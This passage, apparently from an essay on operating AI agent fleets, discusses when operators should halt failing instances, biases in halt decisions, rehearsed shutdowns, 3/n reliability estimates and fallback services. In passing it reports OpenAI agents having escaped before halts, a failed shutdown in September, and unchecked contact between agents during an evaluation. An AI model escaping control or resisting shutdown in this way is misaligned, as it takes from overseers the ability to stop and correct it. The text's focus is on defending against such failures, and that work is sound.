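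Under the criterion for a scoped halt, if each unsafe act does $100,000 of harm, the operator should halt the group when the chance of a fault is above 5%. If $90,000 of that harm falls on outsiders and the operator counts only its own $10,000, it will wait until the chance is above 50%. An engineer who often sees reports of lost revenue but rarely sees the damage to outsiders could make the same mistake without being dishonest.

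It is harder to establish whether commercial pressure has prevented halts. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) asks whether AI companies will slow down or put their financial ambitions first. It cites Anthropic's February decision to weaken its commitment to pause development, and a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to say less about the dangers of AI. Neither example involves a decision about particular instances that had begun to fail.

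OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi that getting safety right matters more than "any company's momentum". He added that OpenAI had moved a lot of its computing power to alignment research and monitoring. OpenAI also halted expensive work twice within three months, which is better evidence of that priority than his statement, though both halts came after its agents had escaped.

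OpenAI wrongly decided on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, before most of the damage was done. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes the company's admission that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The staff involved may have felt pressure to finish the evaluation, or may have misunderstood what they saw. OpenAI's account supports the second explanation, since the people in charge of incident response didn't know how much the contact between agents mattered.

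Officials can be biased toward halting, because people will blame a regulator for an accident it could have prevented but may never notice the benefits lost in an unnecessary halt. An outside reviewer with access to the same records as the operator, and no stake in the release or in the regulator's reputation, could correct both this bias and the operator's opposite one. The reviewer would be most useful for restarts, when there is usually time for a second opinion.

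### Rehearsed halts and fallback services

The failed shutdown in September is the strongest reason to rehearse. An operator can send a test alert without warning, let the staff on duty respond as they would to a real one, and time how long they take to notice it, decide to halt, and stop the instances. Afterwards someone checks that no instance kept running, that no payments are half finished, and that the instances can restart. Rehearsing on a small group limits the disruption, but the operator also needs to rehearse occasionally on a large one, because a command that stops 50 instances may not stop 20,000.

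A few rehearsals can expose a badly broken shutdown, since one that fails half the time has only about a 3% chance of working five times in a row. Showing that a shutdown is reliable takes many more. By the 3/n rule, 30 rehearsals without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails less than 10% of the time. So the operator also needs a backup that works in a different way, such as cutting off the instances' credentials and network access if the command to stop them fails.

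Shelby argues for fallback services because a firm may have an accurate, fair and well-documented AI system and still have no rehearsed way to operate without it. British financial regulators already require firms to show that their important services can withstand "severe but plausible" disruptions, and these rules cover AI as well as other technology. Shelby relies on the regulations rather than on measurements, so how much rehearsals shorten a real halt remains uncertain. The evidence for fallbacks themselves is better. For example, ChatGPT kept working while OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o.

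A fallback also makes it easier to halt in time. If an older model and human staff can do 80% of the fleet's work, the cost of halting falls from $5 to $1 per instance-hour. A 1% chance of a fault is then enough to justify a halt, down from 5%, so the engineer on duty can act on a much weaker suspicion.

A fallback helps only if it does not depend on what has failed. The outage that Reporter.gr describes affected ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and the interface that businesses use at the same time, so a company that had planned to switch from one to another would have lost both. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew both in June because of one government order. A customer who used Mythos and kept Fable in reserve would have needed an older model, another company's model, or staff who still knew how to do the work.
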